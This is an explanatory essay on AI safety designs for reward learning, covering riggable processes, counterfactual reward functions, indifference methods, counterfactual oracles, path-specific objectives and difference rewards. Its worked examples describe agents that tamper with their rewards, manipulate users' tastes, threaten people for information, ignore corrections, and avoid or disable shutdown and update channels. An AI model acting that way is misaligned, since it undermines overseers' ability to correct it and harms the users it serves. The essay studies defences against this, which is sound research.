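A game of chess shows why the weaker property is not enough. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward for winning. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. If it does, it gets black's reward when it plays white and white's reward when it plays black.

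The agent has an even chance of getting the reward function that favours white whether or not it makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning, so it will make the swap.

Potential outcomes can describe the difference between uninfluenceable and unriggable processes. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested that an uninfluenceable process is like a treatment with no effect on any individual, and an unriggable one is like a treatment with no average effect. Swapping the chess rewards changes the agent's reward function whichever way the coin lands, but the changes cancel out on average.

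Experiments can show that a process is riggable but may not show that it is uninfluenceable. If researchers randomly assigned each child to ask one parent, half of the children asking each parent would hear "banker", whether the parents always agreed or answered independently. The two cases differ only in what the parent the child didn't ask would have said.

Armstrong and his co-authors prove more generally that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same probabilities for all observations and the same average reward function after every history. The post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates the theorem with a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career. Once the child has chosen a parent, the ghost possesses that parent and answers. Everything the child can observe is as likely as it would be with two independent parents,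 but the answer no longer depends on whom the child asks.

The difference appears when the child gets more information. Suppose it learns from its mother's diary that she will say banker. If the parents are independent, asking her is now worth 10, while asking the father is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so the child can rig the result. If the diary belongs to the ghost, it changes the expected answer of both parents equally. A process that is unriggable but influenceable therefore depends on a balance of probabilities that new evidence will usually upset.

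Some newer proposals for limiting an AI system's influence on people also compare probabilities or averages. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) counts a system as influencing a person's reward function if the function's possible paths over time have different probabilities under the system's policy than under a policy of doing nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) limits the distance between a user's expected preferences under the system's policy and under a baseline policy. Researchers could estimate both quantities by assigning some users to the baseline. But neither test would detect a change like the chess swap, which reverses every individual result and leaves the totals unchanged.

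### When a riggable learner gives up reward for certain

A riggable process can lead an agent to do something that is worse under every reward function it might adopt. Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions.

| Whom the child asks | Value under the banker function | Value under the doctor function | Function the child learns | Reward it receives |
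|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | doctor | 1 |

Both functions rate asking the father one point higher. The child asks the mother anyway, because her answer gives it the more generous function.

Armstrong and his co-authors prove that every riggable process can be relabelled so that it produces such a loss. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another but keeps the rule that determines which one the agent learns. They start from a point where two actions, a and b, lead to different average reward functions. They then choose the replacements so that the function learned after a gives 1 to a and 2 to b, while the function learned after b gives −1 to a and 0 to b. The agent picks a because it receives 1 for a and would receive 0 for b, even though both functions give b one point more than a.

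An unriggable process cannot produce this behaviour under any relabelling, because the agent expects the same average reward function whatever it does. A policy that is certain to do better by every function also does better by their average. If the process is riggable, only the choice of reward functions can prevent a certain loss, so the theorem does not establish whether a designer's own functions will cause one.

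### Making any learning process uninfluenceable

The envelope suggests a general repair. Choose a fixed default policy s, such as doing nothing or asking a particular person. For each environment μ, work out which reward functions the original process would have learned if the agent had followed s, and treat those as the correct ones:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | s, μ) P(R | h).

The policy the agent actually follows does not appear on the right-hand side. The agent can learn more about μ from its actions, and so about the correct reward function, but its actions cannot change that function.

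If the default is to ask the mother, the child's reward function is whatever she would say. Asking the father helps only if his answer is evidence about hers. In the chess game, if the default is to leave the rewards alone and the coin's result counts as part of the environment, the agent gains nothing from the swap and tries to win.

The designer can also use algebra to make a process unriggable, though not uninfluenceable. After each action, the designer adds a correction to the learned reward function so that its expected value stays what it would have been under the default policy. Unlike the counterfactual construction, which uses only functions that the original process could have learned, this method can produce strange functions, such as one and a half times the first original function minus half the second.

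### The two parents in a gridworld

Armstrong and his co-authors tested the construction in a gridworld four squares wide and three high. The agent starts with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Money lies just to the north and a stethoscope just to the south. The banker function gives 10 for reaching the money and the doctor function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Both functions subtract 0.1 for every step, including the last. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall.

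The standard agent gives the two reward functions equal weight until it visits a parent, then adopts the answer of the first parent it visits. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk east to the mother, so its correct reward function is whatever she would say. The researchers trained both agents by Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each set of beliefs about the parents, and scored both by the mother's answer.

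| Parents' answers | Standard agent | Score | Counterfactual agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | takes the money without asking | −0.1 | takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | asks the father and obeys | 2.45 | asks the mother and obeys | 5.0 |

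In the top row, both agents know what the mother will say. The standard agent still has to hear her say it before the banker function counts in full, so it takes four extra steps to ask her. This is a certain loss of the kind in the theorem, because walking straight to the money is better under both functions.

When both parents would say doctor, the standard agent avoids asking. Until it asks, it keeps half the weight on the banker function, so taking the money seems to be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor function, which either parent would have given it, the result is −0.1.

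With independent parents, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It calculates its reward as either 9.7 or 0.7, an average of 5.2. But half the time the mother would have disagreed, so the agent has fetched the wrong object and its true reward is −0.3. Its true average is therefore 0.5 × 5.2 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. When the parents always agree, both agents ask the father and average 5.2.

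The scores of 2.45 and 5.0 depend on the researchers' decision that the mother is right. If they had made the father the authority and the default, both agents would have asked him and scored 5.2. The other two comparisons are more convincing because they don't depend on this decision. The detour to the mother is wasteful under both functions, and avoiding the question is a mistake whichever parent is right, because both would have given the same answer. These two comparisons show the construction working when the agent already has correct beliefs about what its parents would say, but don't test how it would acquire them.

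### The counterfactual reward function

Everitt and colleagues use the same idea to prevent tampering. They score the agent with its counterfactual reward function, which is the implemented reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy. They suggest training this policy in an isolated simulation until it is reasonably competent, but perhaps still below human level.

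Let S_i(p, u) be the state at step i if the agent follows policy p and the background variables have the values u. Let Θ_i(p, u) be the implemented reward function at that step. A standard agent chooses the policy p that maximises

E[Σ_i R(S_i(p, u); Θ_i(p, u))].

The counterfactual agent replaces p with the safe policy s in one place:

E[Σ_i R(S_i(p, u); Θ_i(s, u))].

The expectation is over u, and both potential outcomes in each term belong to the same u. The states are those the agent actually brings about, but the reward function that scores them comes from a world with the same user and circumstances in which the agent followed s.

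The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld shows the effect of the change. Suppose the user wants diamonds, not rocks, and the safe policy is to visit the user and avoid the parameter tiles. The scores below are for one step with the objects in the goal area.

| Policy p | Objects in the goal area | Score under Θ(p) | Score under Θ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user and gather the diamond | one diamond | 1 | 1 |
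| Set both parameters to +1 and gather everything | one diamond, one rock | 2 | 0 |

Unlike a standard agent, the counterfactual agent does not prefer to tamper. It could still step on the parameter tiles, but this would not affect its score.

A twin network shows the same thing as a graph. For a single step, with asterisks marking the hypothetical copies, it looks like this:

```
Actual world         A  ──► S  ──► Θ
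                            │
                            └───────────► R

▲
Hypothetical world   A* ──► S* ──► Θ* ────┘

Shared background    U  ──► S, Θ, S*, Θ*
```

The agent chooses the action A, and the safe policy chooses A*. The background variables U include the user's intended reward function. The only directed path from A to the reward R goes through the state S. The actual reward function Θ has no arrow into R, so the agent gains no reward by changing it.

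When there are several steps, the agent sees Θ before it chooses later actions. The user's actual updates are evidence about what the user would have done in the hypothetical world, so the agent has a reason to keep them informative and to keep the user able to make them. If, as before, the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, the agent has no other reason to influence Θ. Its objective also stays the same from step to step, so it avoids the inconsistency found in agents that judge the future by their current reward function.

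### How the agent chooses an action

Everitt and his co-authors turn the objective into an algorithm, which needs a causal model of the states and the user's updates, the history so far, and the safe policy. The agent chooses its next action as follows:

1. Take a candidate policy p.
2. Draw the future states and updates that would follow from the history so far under p.
3. Infer the user's intended reward function from all the states and updates, past and imagined.
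4. Return to the first state, and draw the updates that a user with this intention would have made if the agent had followed the safe policy from the beginning.
5. Work out the reward function that these hypothetical updates would have produced.
6. Add up the reward that this function gives to the states drawn in step 2.
7. Repeat for every candidate policy, and take the next action of the one with the highest total.

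Steps 3 to 5 are abduction, action and prediction. To estimate an expected total, the agent would have to repeat steps 2 to 6 many times for each policy.

The algorithm treats updates from the actual world only as evidence, because the agent may have tampered with them. A safe policy would not have tampered with the updates in the hypothetical world, so step 5 can use a simple rule that treats whatever the user says there as true.

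Everitt and his co-authors apply this to a rocks-and-diamonds gridworld in which the agent learns from feedback. An expert in the left half of the map gives the correct reward parameters. A fool elsewhere approves of everything, which sets both parameters to +1. A standard agent usually earns more by visiting the fool and gathering whatever it finds. The safe policy stays in the left half, where it can meet only the expert.

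Suppose the agent has explored the whole map and heard from both the expert and the fool, and the expert's feedback was that diamonds are good and rocks are bad. When the agent considers a policy of returning to the fool and gathering everything, step 2 predicts a goal area with rocks and diamonds. Step 3 recovers the expert's parameters. In step 4 an agent following the safe policy meets only the expert, so step 5 produces the same parameters and step 6 subtracts a point for every rock. Gathering only diamonds therefore scores higher. An agent that had not yet met the expert would be unsure of the result of step 3, and would have a reason to go and ask the expert.

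Like direct learning, the algorithm infers the intended reward function, but only as a step in predicting the user's updates. Everitt and his co-authors therefore expect it to be less sensitive to some errors in how the designer describes the user's intentions. If two descriptions differ only in how they name the possible intentions, they predict the same updates and lead to the same choices.

### When the user makes a mistake

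The formula for the counterfactual objective evaluates both worlds at the same u, so any chance event that the agent does not affect turns out the same way in both. Step 4 of the algorithm, however, keeps only the first state and the intended reward function, and resamples everything else, including any randomness in how the user responds.

Suppose a user wants either rocks or diamonds, with equal probability, and sets the reward function when the agent visits. Ten per cent of the time the user slips and enters the wrong one. The safe policy would have visited the user, and the agent has in fact done so. If the slip is shared between the worlds, the actual and hypothetical updates always agree. If it is redrawn, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

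0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Suppose the correct object is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. The expected score for gathering the object the user asked for is then 1 if the slip is shared and 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 if it is redrawn. If the agent can gather only rocks or diamonds, it gathers what the user asked for in both cases.

If a third object is worth 0.7 under either reward function, the two kinds of agent choose differently. An agent that shares the slip still gathers what the user asked for. An agent that redraws the slip gathers the third object, since it values the requested one at only 0.64. That choice is worse for the user, because the requested object is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average under the user's real intentions. The agent that redraws the slip counts the risk of a slip twice, once when inferring the intention and again when predicting the hypothetical update.

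Redrawing does better when the agent has other evidence. Suppose the user asked for diamonds, but the agent finds a shopping list showing that the user wanted rocks. With a shared slip, the user would have made the same mistake in the hypothetical world, so the agent gathers diamonds even though it knows the user wants rocks. If the slip is redrawn, the hypothetical user would have asked for rocks with probability 0.9, so the agent gathers rocks.

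A user who likes two tasks equally might pick one on a whim, which is not a mistake. An agent that redraws that random choice has no reason to do the task the user picked. In the chess game, redrawing the coin flip is worse, because the agent would give equal weight to the reward function that favours white and the one that favours black. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the agent would expect a reward of 0.5 however it played and would have no incentive to win.

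The two versions give the same result if the intended reward function and the first state completely determine the user's updates. They also give the same result if nothing the agent does or brings about is correlated with the randomness, for example because the agent never meets the user or sees any effect of the slip.

The difference remains after averaging over many cases. Oberst and Sontag proved that the average counterfactual reward is the same for every mechanism that fits the data, but in their setting the whole reward comes from one hypothetical world. Here the states come from the actual world and the reward function from the hypothetical one, so the average depends on how the two worlds are related, and in the example it is either 1 or 0.64.

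Experiments cannot determine which figure is right, because they can show that users slip 10 per cent of the time under each policy but not whether the same users would slip under both. The two updates would agree in 80 per cent of cases if no user would slip under both policies, and in 100 per cent if the same users would always slip under both. A user who misread a label would probably make the same mistake whenever the agent arrived, but one whose finger slipped might not.

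The designer therefore has to decide what to carry over, and can easily do so without noticing. If the model describes the user's intention as "what the user will enter", the slip becomes part of the intention, and the same algorithm shares it. The predictions about actual updates all stay the same, but the rate of agreement rises from 82 to 100 per cent. Armstrong and his co-authors' construction involves the same decision, because it shares whatever they include in the environment μ and redraws whatever they leave to chance within μ.

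Newer methods can reuse the randomness in recorded events. *Look Back* (2026) describes models that predict how an observed sequence would have changed under another action, and compares them to programs that edit a picture instead of generating a new one. These models don't need a separate model of how the background variables are distributed. But an agent still needs the right mechanism to know which parts of the sequence to leave unchanged. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) points out that analysts rarely know this mechanism.

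## How counterfactual rewards fail, and related designs

A counterfactual reward function removes an agent's reason to tamper with its reward, but it makes the agent's goal depend on a hypothetical world in which the agent followed a safe policy. Even if the agent doesn't tamper with anything, it can pursue the wrong goal if the designer chooses that world badly or the agent predicts it badly.

### A safe policy that never asks, or that influences the answer

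In the gridworld with two parents, the default policy was to walk to the mother. If the default had instead been to pick up one of the objects without asking either parent, the correct reward function would always be the equal mixture of the banker and doctor functions that Armstrong and colleagues assign to an agent that has not asked. Taking the money would then score 4.9 and taking the stethoscope 0.4. The process would be uninfluenceable, but the agent would learn nothing from it and would take the money even if it had just heard both parents say "doctor".

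A safe policy that does consult the user can affect the answer. If the policy is to ask "You want the diamonds, don't you?", a compliant user may agree, and the agent will treat that agreement as correct. Everitt and colleagues reply that the safe policy is fixed in advance and designed to have as little influence as possible, so its result may be a good guide to what an unmanipulated user wants. This rules out a policy that steers the user for the agent's gain, but the policy could still steer the user by accident.

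### Ignored corrections

Suppose a household robot breaks a vase while fetching diamonds, and its user adds a penalty for breakages. Under the safe policy, the robot would have gone to the user and stayed there, so no vase would have broken and the user would never have thought of adding the penalty. A robot that predicts this correctly will ignore the penalty and go on breaking vases.

Everitt and his co-authors acknowledge the problem and suggest a second safeguard. The robot would plan as if nobody will ever change how it learns its reward function, so it would have no reason to prevent such a change. If it ignored a correction, the user could replace the learning process with one that simply outputs the current reward function.

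This lets people intervene, but only by giving up the counterfactual design. Armstrong and his co-authors describe the same trade-off: a learning process that people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal in advance.

### Getting information by force

The counterfactual agent cannot change the correct reward function, but it gains by learning it sooner. When the two parents answer independently, the agent averages 5.0 by walking to the mother and doing what she says. It would average 4.9 by taking the money without asking, and 5.4 if it knew her answer from the start. A faster way of getting the answer, such as reading her diary or frightening her into calling out, could therefore raise its average by up to 0.4.

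A reward function with a large enough penalty for threats would stop the agent from frightening people to get information. However, the hypothetical user has to supply that penalty, and may never have thought to forbid threats because nobody has threatened them.

### Worlds that drift apart

The algorithm in the previous section starts the hypothetical world at the agent's first step. Suppose an assistant has helped its user move abroad. A year later, the user in the hypothetical world still lives in the old city and wants reminders about the old commute. The assistant would score its actions by what this hypothetical user wants.

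*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) identifies a similar fault in an earlier method that moves learning programs between separate copies of an environment. The copies diverge over time, so the method works poorly over many steps. Their method instead restarts the hypothetical world from the present state at every decision. This keeps the two worlds close, but everything the agent has already changed becomes part of the starting point.

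### Predictions that are uncertain and expensive

As the example of the user's slip showed, data on how users respond under each policy may not determine how one user's actual and hypothetical responses are related. Everitt and his co-authors reply that an agent can estimate the hypothetical reward function if the mechanisms behind it are learnable and work the same way in the actual and hypothetical worlds. These conditions may not hold. For example, a user who has spent months with a pushy agent may have learned to give short, guarded answers, and an agent that learned from those answers would wrongly expect the same ones under a gentler policy.

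The calculation also takes a lot of computing time. An agent with four possible moves at each of ten steps has 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences to compare, and the algorithm has to simulate both worlds for each one. A practical program would have to search selectively and accept approximate answers.

### Indifference methods

Several related designs use a hypothetical differently. Indifference methods adjust an agent's reward so that it gains nothing by influencing a particular event. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates them with a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. Half of the people who arrive are adults, and the robot can judge this correctly from appearance two-thirds of the time.

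The robot loses a point for asking to see ID. Staff check one person in a hundred, and the robot also loses a point if they find a mistake. At the bar, it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. Giving wristbands only to people who look like adults would earn about 0.50 per person, while giving one to everybody earns 0.99, so the robot does the latter. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe several remedies.

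- **Policy counterfactual.** The reward for a drink depends on whether the person would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. If Y is that hypothetical event, the robot maximises the expected value of P(Y)R₀ + (1 − P(Y))R₁, where P(Y) is the probability of Y given what it has seen, and R₀ and R₁ are the rewards for the two cases. Counterfactual reward functions use the same construction, and Armstrong and O'Rourke note that it gives people no control in the actual world.
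- **Causal counterfactual.** Drinks count only for people whom the staff happened to check, with +1 for an adult and −1 for a minor. The staff's checks now matter in the actual world, but the method gives up the score for the other 99 per cent. It also needs a check that the robot cannot influence or rule out. If the robot knew that nobody had checked a person, serving that person would score 0 either way.
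- **Effective disbelief.** The robot receives a constant reward whenever an event Z happens, and its normal reward otherwise. It then behaves as if Z were impossible. If Z is "the staff do not check this person", the robot acts as if they check everybody. It gives up any preparation for Z.
- **Corrective rewards.** When the robot moves from the entrance to the bar, it receives the future reward it could have expected under its old reward function, minus what it now expects under the new one. A wristband that will earn a point at the bar costs a point at the changeover. The robot therefore works at the entrance as if the bar did not exist, and gives up planning for the change.

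Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already found a weakness in what he calls a "very naive" version of indifference. An agent that obeys a shutdown command receives the reward it would have expected from that point on. It therefore has no reason to resist once it reaches the state where people can press the button, but it may have a reason to avoid that state. The agent accepts the risk of shutdown if a detour around the state would slightly reduce its reward, but takes the detour if it would slightly increase its reward, perhaps because the button's parts are useful for something else.

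In Carey's example, the agent's reward function has a 10 per cent chance of a sign error. When the detour has a small cost, people can achieve an average reward of 0.9. When the detour has a small benefit, the faulty agent causes a loss of 50 in 5 per cent of cases, and people cannot achieve a positive average reward whatever instructions they give. Raising the compensation to match the value of the detour makes the agent indifferent, so nothing determines which option it chooses.

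Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem about corrective rewards avoids this objection by assuming that the change happens at a fixed time. If the agent could prevent the change and gain by doing so, the objection would apply to their method too, because the correction replaces only the reward the agent could still have earned when the change happened.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a newer version for agents that can reject updates to their goals at no cost. It scores every action by what the action would be worth if the agent rejected updates, and adds a small bonus δ if the agent accepts them:

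score = Q(s, action while rejecting updates) + δ × (1 if the agent accepts, 0 if not).

Q is the expected long-run value under the original goal. Every score is calculated as if the agent rejects the update, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding an update, and the bonus makes it accept. The agent still receives updates that improve its abilities, but it does not plan for the resulting gains because the scores leave them out. Carey's profitable detour remains a problem, because the agent would still choose an action that happens to disable the update channel if the action's other benefits were worth more than δ.

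### The counterfactual oracle

The policy counterfactual requires predictions about a world that nobody observes. A counterfactual oracle avoids this by making its hypothetical world happen from time to time. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes such an oracle, a program that answers questions about the future. Usually it receives a reward of 0 and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome, and scores the answer automatically. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.

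Let I be 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F the quantity in question and o the oracle's answer. With a squared-error score, the oracle maximises

E[−I × (F − o)²].

The best answer is E[F | erasure], the average value of F when nobody reads the answer. The oracle has no reason to manipulate its readers, because it gets no reward when someone reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as a twin network in which no path leads from the actual world to the reward.

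Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast p for a company that would otherwise have earned v, its profit becomes 0.7v + 0.6p. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of forecasts that people read could make a forecast that comes true because they read it. For v = 6, that forecast is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to forecast 6. Its error fell to zero when the forecast was erased before anyone read it, but not when people read it, because publishing a forecast of 6 raises the profit to 7.8.

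The design therefore sacrifices accuracy about the world in which people use the oracle's answers. The oracle also learns only from erasures, and only about questions whose answers a machine can score. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when an erasure happens. The design also requires that people not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first would then forecast a world in which they have read the second one's answer.

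In return, data can identify E[F | erasure], unlike the policy counterfactual, because erasures are random and E[F | erasure] is therefore an ordinary experimental average.

### Separate worlds for learning and planning

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) has the agent plan in a hypothetical world. The agent first learns how the real world works, in what Holtman calls the learning world. It then builds a planning world that differs from the real one in chosen ways, finds the action with the highest expected total reward there, and performs that action in reality.

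One of Holtman's agents has a terminal through which people can replace its reward function. The agent can either make ten paperclips or type in a new function that gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points per step. With an accurate planning world, it would type in the new function. In Holtman's planning world, the function now in the terminal scores all future steps, so the agent gains nothing by replacing it and makes paperclips. Pressing a stop button likewise has no effect in the planning world, so the agent has no direct reason to guard the button.

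The agent gives up an accurate forecast of its own future, and the inaccuracy can cause trouble. Holtman describes several remaining problems:

- The terminal still consists of useful metal in the planning world, so the agent might take it apart to make paperclips. Holtman suggests keeping it far from the factory and providing cheaper scrap nearby.
- The agent's model of people may predict how they would react to a terminal that does not work. In Holtman's earlier simulations, the people in the planning world attacked the agent for this reason. The real agent may then prepare for a fight that nobody intends to start.
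- If the agent builds a second agent to help it, the second agent will probably have no stop button.

Holtman also proposes an oracle that needs no real erasures, because people in its planning world always see a blank screen. This avoids having to hide answers, but the oracle then has to predict how people react to a blank screen without experimental data, since it has never shown them one. Holtman suggests learning this from occasions when people received answers to unrelated questions.

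### Removing influence along chosen paths

Path-specific objectives change the forecast only along the causal paths the designer selects. Farquhar and his co-authors apply them to "delicate" parts of the world, where a reward is hard to specify and an agent could easily manipulate the outcome. A person's political beliefs may be one example.

Let Z be the delicate part, a the action under consideration and ā a default action. The agent maximises

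E[U(a, Z_ā)],

the expected utility of taking a if Z developed as it would have under ā. A counterfactual reward function is the special case in which Z is the reward function and the safe policy supplies the default. The designer can also use a simple rule for how Z normally changes, or hold Z at its present value.

In one test, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. It gets a reward of 1 for taking a long path and 10 for taking a short one, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. A standard agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. The path-specific agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one. But if it pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short path, because it bases each new decision on the current state of the world.

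A second test used a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw. Over 100 runs, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. But tastes still drifted, as they did even when a program chose articles at random. Removing an agent's incentive to influence something makes it safe only if unintended influence does little harm. Farquhar and his co-authors call this condition stability and consider it hard to prove.

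The small amount of computation also depended on having a simulator. Without a simulator, experiments generally cannot identify the objective when it covers more than one step. Suppose the articles shown today affect how often a user visits tomorrow, and visits affect both later clicks and later tastes. Calculating the objective requires the number of visits under a for the clicks and under ā for the tastes, but the same user cannot produce both.

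### One recommender, several objectives

A hypothetical recommender shows how these objectives differ. Now, 20 per cent of its users like crime stories. It can show one of three feeds for a month, or none. The crime feed contains ten stories. Users who like crime stories by the end of the month click on all ten, and the rest click on none. The number of clicks on each of the other two feeds doesn't depend on users' tastes. One of these, the steadying feed, keeps tastes as they are.

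| Feed | Users who like crime stories afterwards | Clicks per user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0 |
| Steadying | 20% | 4 |
| Varied | 40% | 5 |
| Crime | 80% | 8 |

The comparison includes one more design, the side-effect penalty, which researchers including Alexander Turner and Victoria Krakovna have developed. A penalised agent maximises reward minus a penalty for the distance between the actual result and a baseline. Here it loses one point for every ten percentage points by which the share of users who like crime stories differs from the baseline. The agent therefore loses points for changing users' tastes, whatever its reason, whereas a path-specific agent only gains nothing by changing them.

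| What the program maximises | Steadying | Varied | Crime | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 4 | 5 | 8 | crime |
| Path-specific clicks, varied feed as default | 4 | 5 | 4 | varied |
| Path-specific clicks, crime feed as default | 4 | 5 | 8 | crime |
| Clicks in a planning world where tastes stay at 20% | 4 | 5 | 2 | varied |
| Clicks minus penalty, compared with showing no feed | 3 | 4 | 3 | varied |
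| Clicks minus penalty, compared with present tastes | 4 | 3 | 2 | steadying |

A counterfactual reward function or policy counterfactual gives the same scores as the path-specific objective if the crime feed earns clicks only from users who would have liked crime stories under the default. These designs protect users only if the default does. If the service already shows the crime feed and its designers make that the default, the program will keep showing it. The program will choose the varied feed if fewer than half the users would like crime stories under the default.

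Corrective rewards apply when the program's goal changes. If the goal switched from this month's clicks to next month's, these rewards would cancel anything the program could earn next month by changing users' tastes this month. A counterfactual oracle would make forecasts instead of choosing a feed. If users see no feed during an erasure, it would forecast that 30 per cent will like crime stories. Someone who relied on that forecast would expect three clicks per user from the crime feed and choose the varied one. The true share who like crime stories would then be 40 per cent.

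The varied feed still doubles the share of users who like crime stories. Of these designs, only the penalty discourages that change, and its effect depends on the baseline. If the penalty measures change from present tastes, the program chooses the steadying feed, which prevents a change that users would have made by themselves. If it measures change from the tastes users would have if shown nothing, their own change isn't penalized, and the program chooses the varied feed. It would show nothing if the penalty were above five points for every ten percentage points of change.

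The inaction baseline also needs a starting date. For example, an earlier mistake might have raised the share to 80 per cent. If the baseline is a world in which the program never showed anyone a feed, the share there is still 30 per cent, and the program loses five points for leaving users as they are. It would then have a reason to steer them back, which is another way of manipulating their tastes. If the baseline is switching the program off today, the program loses no points for leaving users as they are, so the effects of the mistake remain.

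## Training rewards that compare an action with an alternative

Researchers who train teams of agents often use "counterfactual reward" to mean the team's actual reward minus the reward it would have received if the agent had taken a default action. This method keeps the reward rule fixed, whereas a counterfactual reward function takes its scoring rule from a hypothetical world. The subtraction measures how much the action contributed, but it doesn't prevent tampering. An agent that could raise the team's reward by editing the reward program would still gain from doing so, because the default action doesn't change the program.

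### Difference rewards

Suppose several agents share one team reward G. If each learns from G alone, a useless action looks good whenever the other agents do well. In the late 1990s David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed giving agent i a difference reward instead:

D_i = G(a_i, a_−i) − G(c_i, a_−i).

Here a_i is the agent's action, a_−i stands for the other agents' actions, and c_i is a default such as doing nothing. If the agent switches from a_i to b_i while the others carry on as before, the subtracted term stays the same, so

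D_i(b_i) − D_i(a_i) = G(b_i, a_−i) − G(a_i, a_−i).

When an agent switches to an action that raises its difference reward, the team's reward rises by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that this holds for any term subtracted from the team's reward, as long as the term depends only on the other agents' moves. Regret also compares a result with a quantity that the decision doesn't affect.

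For example, suppose three drones photograph numbered sites, and the team earns one point for each different site photographed. Each drone's default action is to stay on the ground.

| Drone | Sites photographed | Team reward | Team reward without this drone | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 4, 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Drone C is redundant, but it still gets 5 points under the shared reward and would get 1 under a reward for each photograph. Its difference reward is 0. If it moves to site 6, both its difference reward and the team's total rise by 1.

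The guarantee covers only one agent changing at a time. If C also photographed sites 1, 2 and 3, then A and C would both have a difference reward of 0. Neither would lose anything by staying on the ground, but if both did, the team would lose three points.

Difference rewards also make learning faster. In an experiment in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, agents repeatedly chose which night to attend an event. Agents trained on the team reward and agents trained on the difference reward both reached the best result, but those trained on the difference reward reached it much sooner. In a large group, one agent's choice barely changes the team reward, so the agent has trouble detecting its own effect. Agents trained on a third reward, an equal share of the reward for the night they attended, spread themselves evenly over the nights and did worst.

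### The counterfactual baseline

Calculating difference rewards usually takes an extra simulation for each agent, and somebody has to choose the default action. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid both with a method called COMA. They train a critic, a neural network that estimates the team's future reward Q(s, a) from the state s and all the agents' actions a. Agent i's credit is

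A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π_i(b | h_i) Q(s, (b, a_−i)),

where h_i is what the agent has observed. The sum is the counterfactual baseline. It averages the critic's estimates over every action the agent might have taken, weighted by the agent's current policy, with the other agents' actions held fixed.

A policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters in proportion to ∇log π_i(a_i | h_i) times the credit, which makes actions with positive credit more likely. Subtracting a baseline B that doesn't depend on the agent's own action leaves the average change as it was, because

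Σ_a π_i(a | h_i) ∇log π_i(a | h_i) B = B Σ_a ∇π_i(a | h_i) = B ∇1 = 0.

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1.

The baseline changes only the noise in the updates. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose either of two actions, with rewards of 100 and 102, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the better one. The gradient term is then +0.5 for the better action and −0.5 for the worse. Without a baseline, the updates are +51 and −50, which average 0.5. Subtracting a baseline of 101 from the rewards makes both updates 0.5.

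Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate controller for each unit. The table gives average win percentages.

| Battle | COMA | Same kind of critic, one baseline for all agents | Best independent learners | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87 | 83 | 56 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 81 | 71 | 63 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 82 | 76 | 57 | 70 |
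| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 47 | 39 | 27 | 63 |

COMA beat the other learning methods in all four battles, though the hand-written rule won the last one more often than COMA did. StarCraft could not be reset and replayed exactly, so these results show that the agents played better but not that the critic assigned credit correctly.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) uses a simulation in which eight firefighting agents each choose among 20 actions. The program can replay any moment with the same random events, which let Moghaddasi check credit directly. Training on difference rewards from one-step replays lowered the burn score, which measures how long the map burned, from 26.6 per cent under a shared reward to 20.9 per cent. Training on credit from a COMA-style critic did no better than the shared reward.

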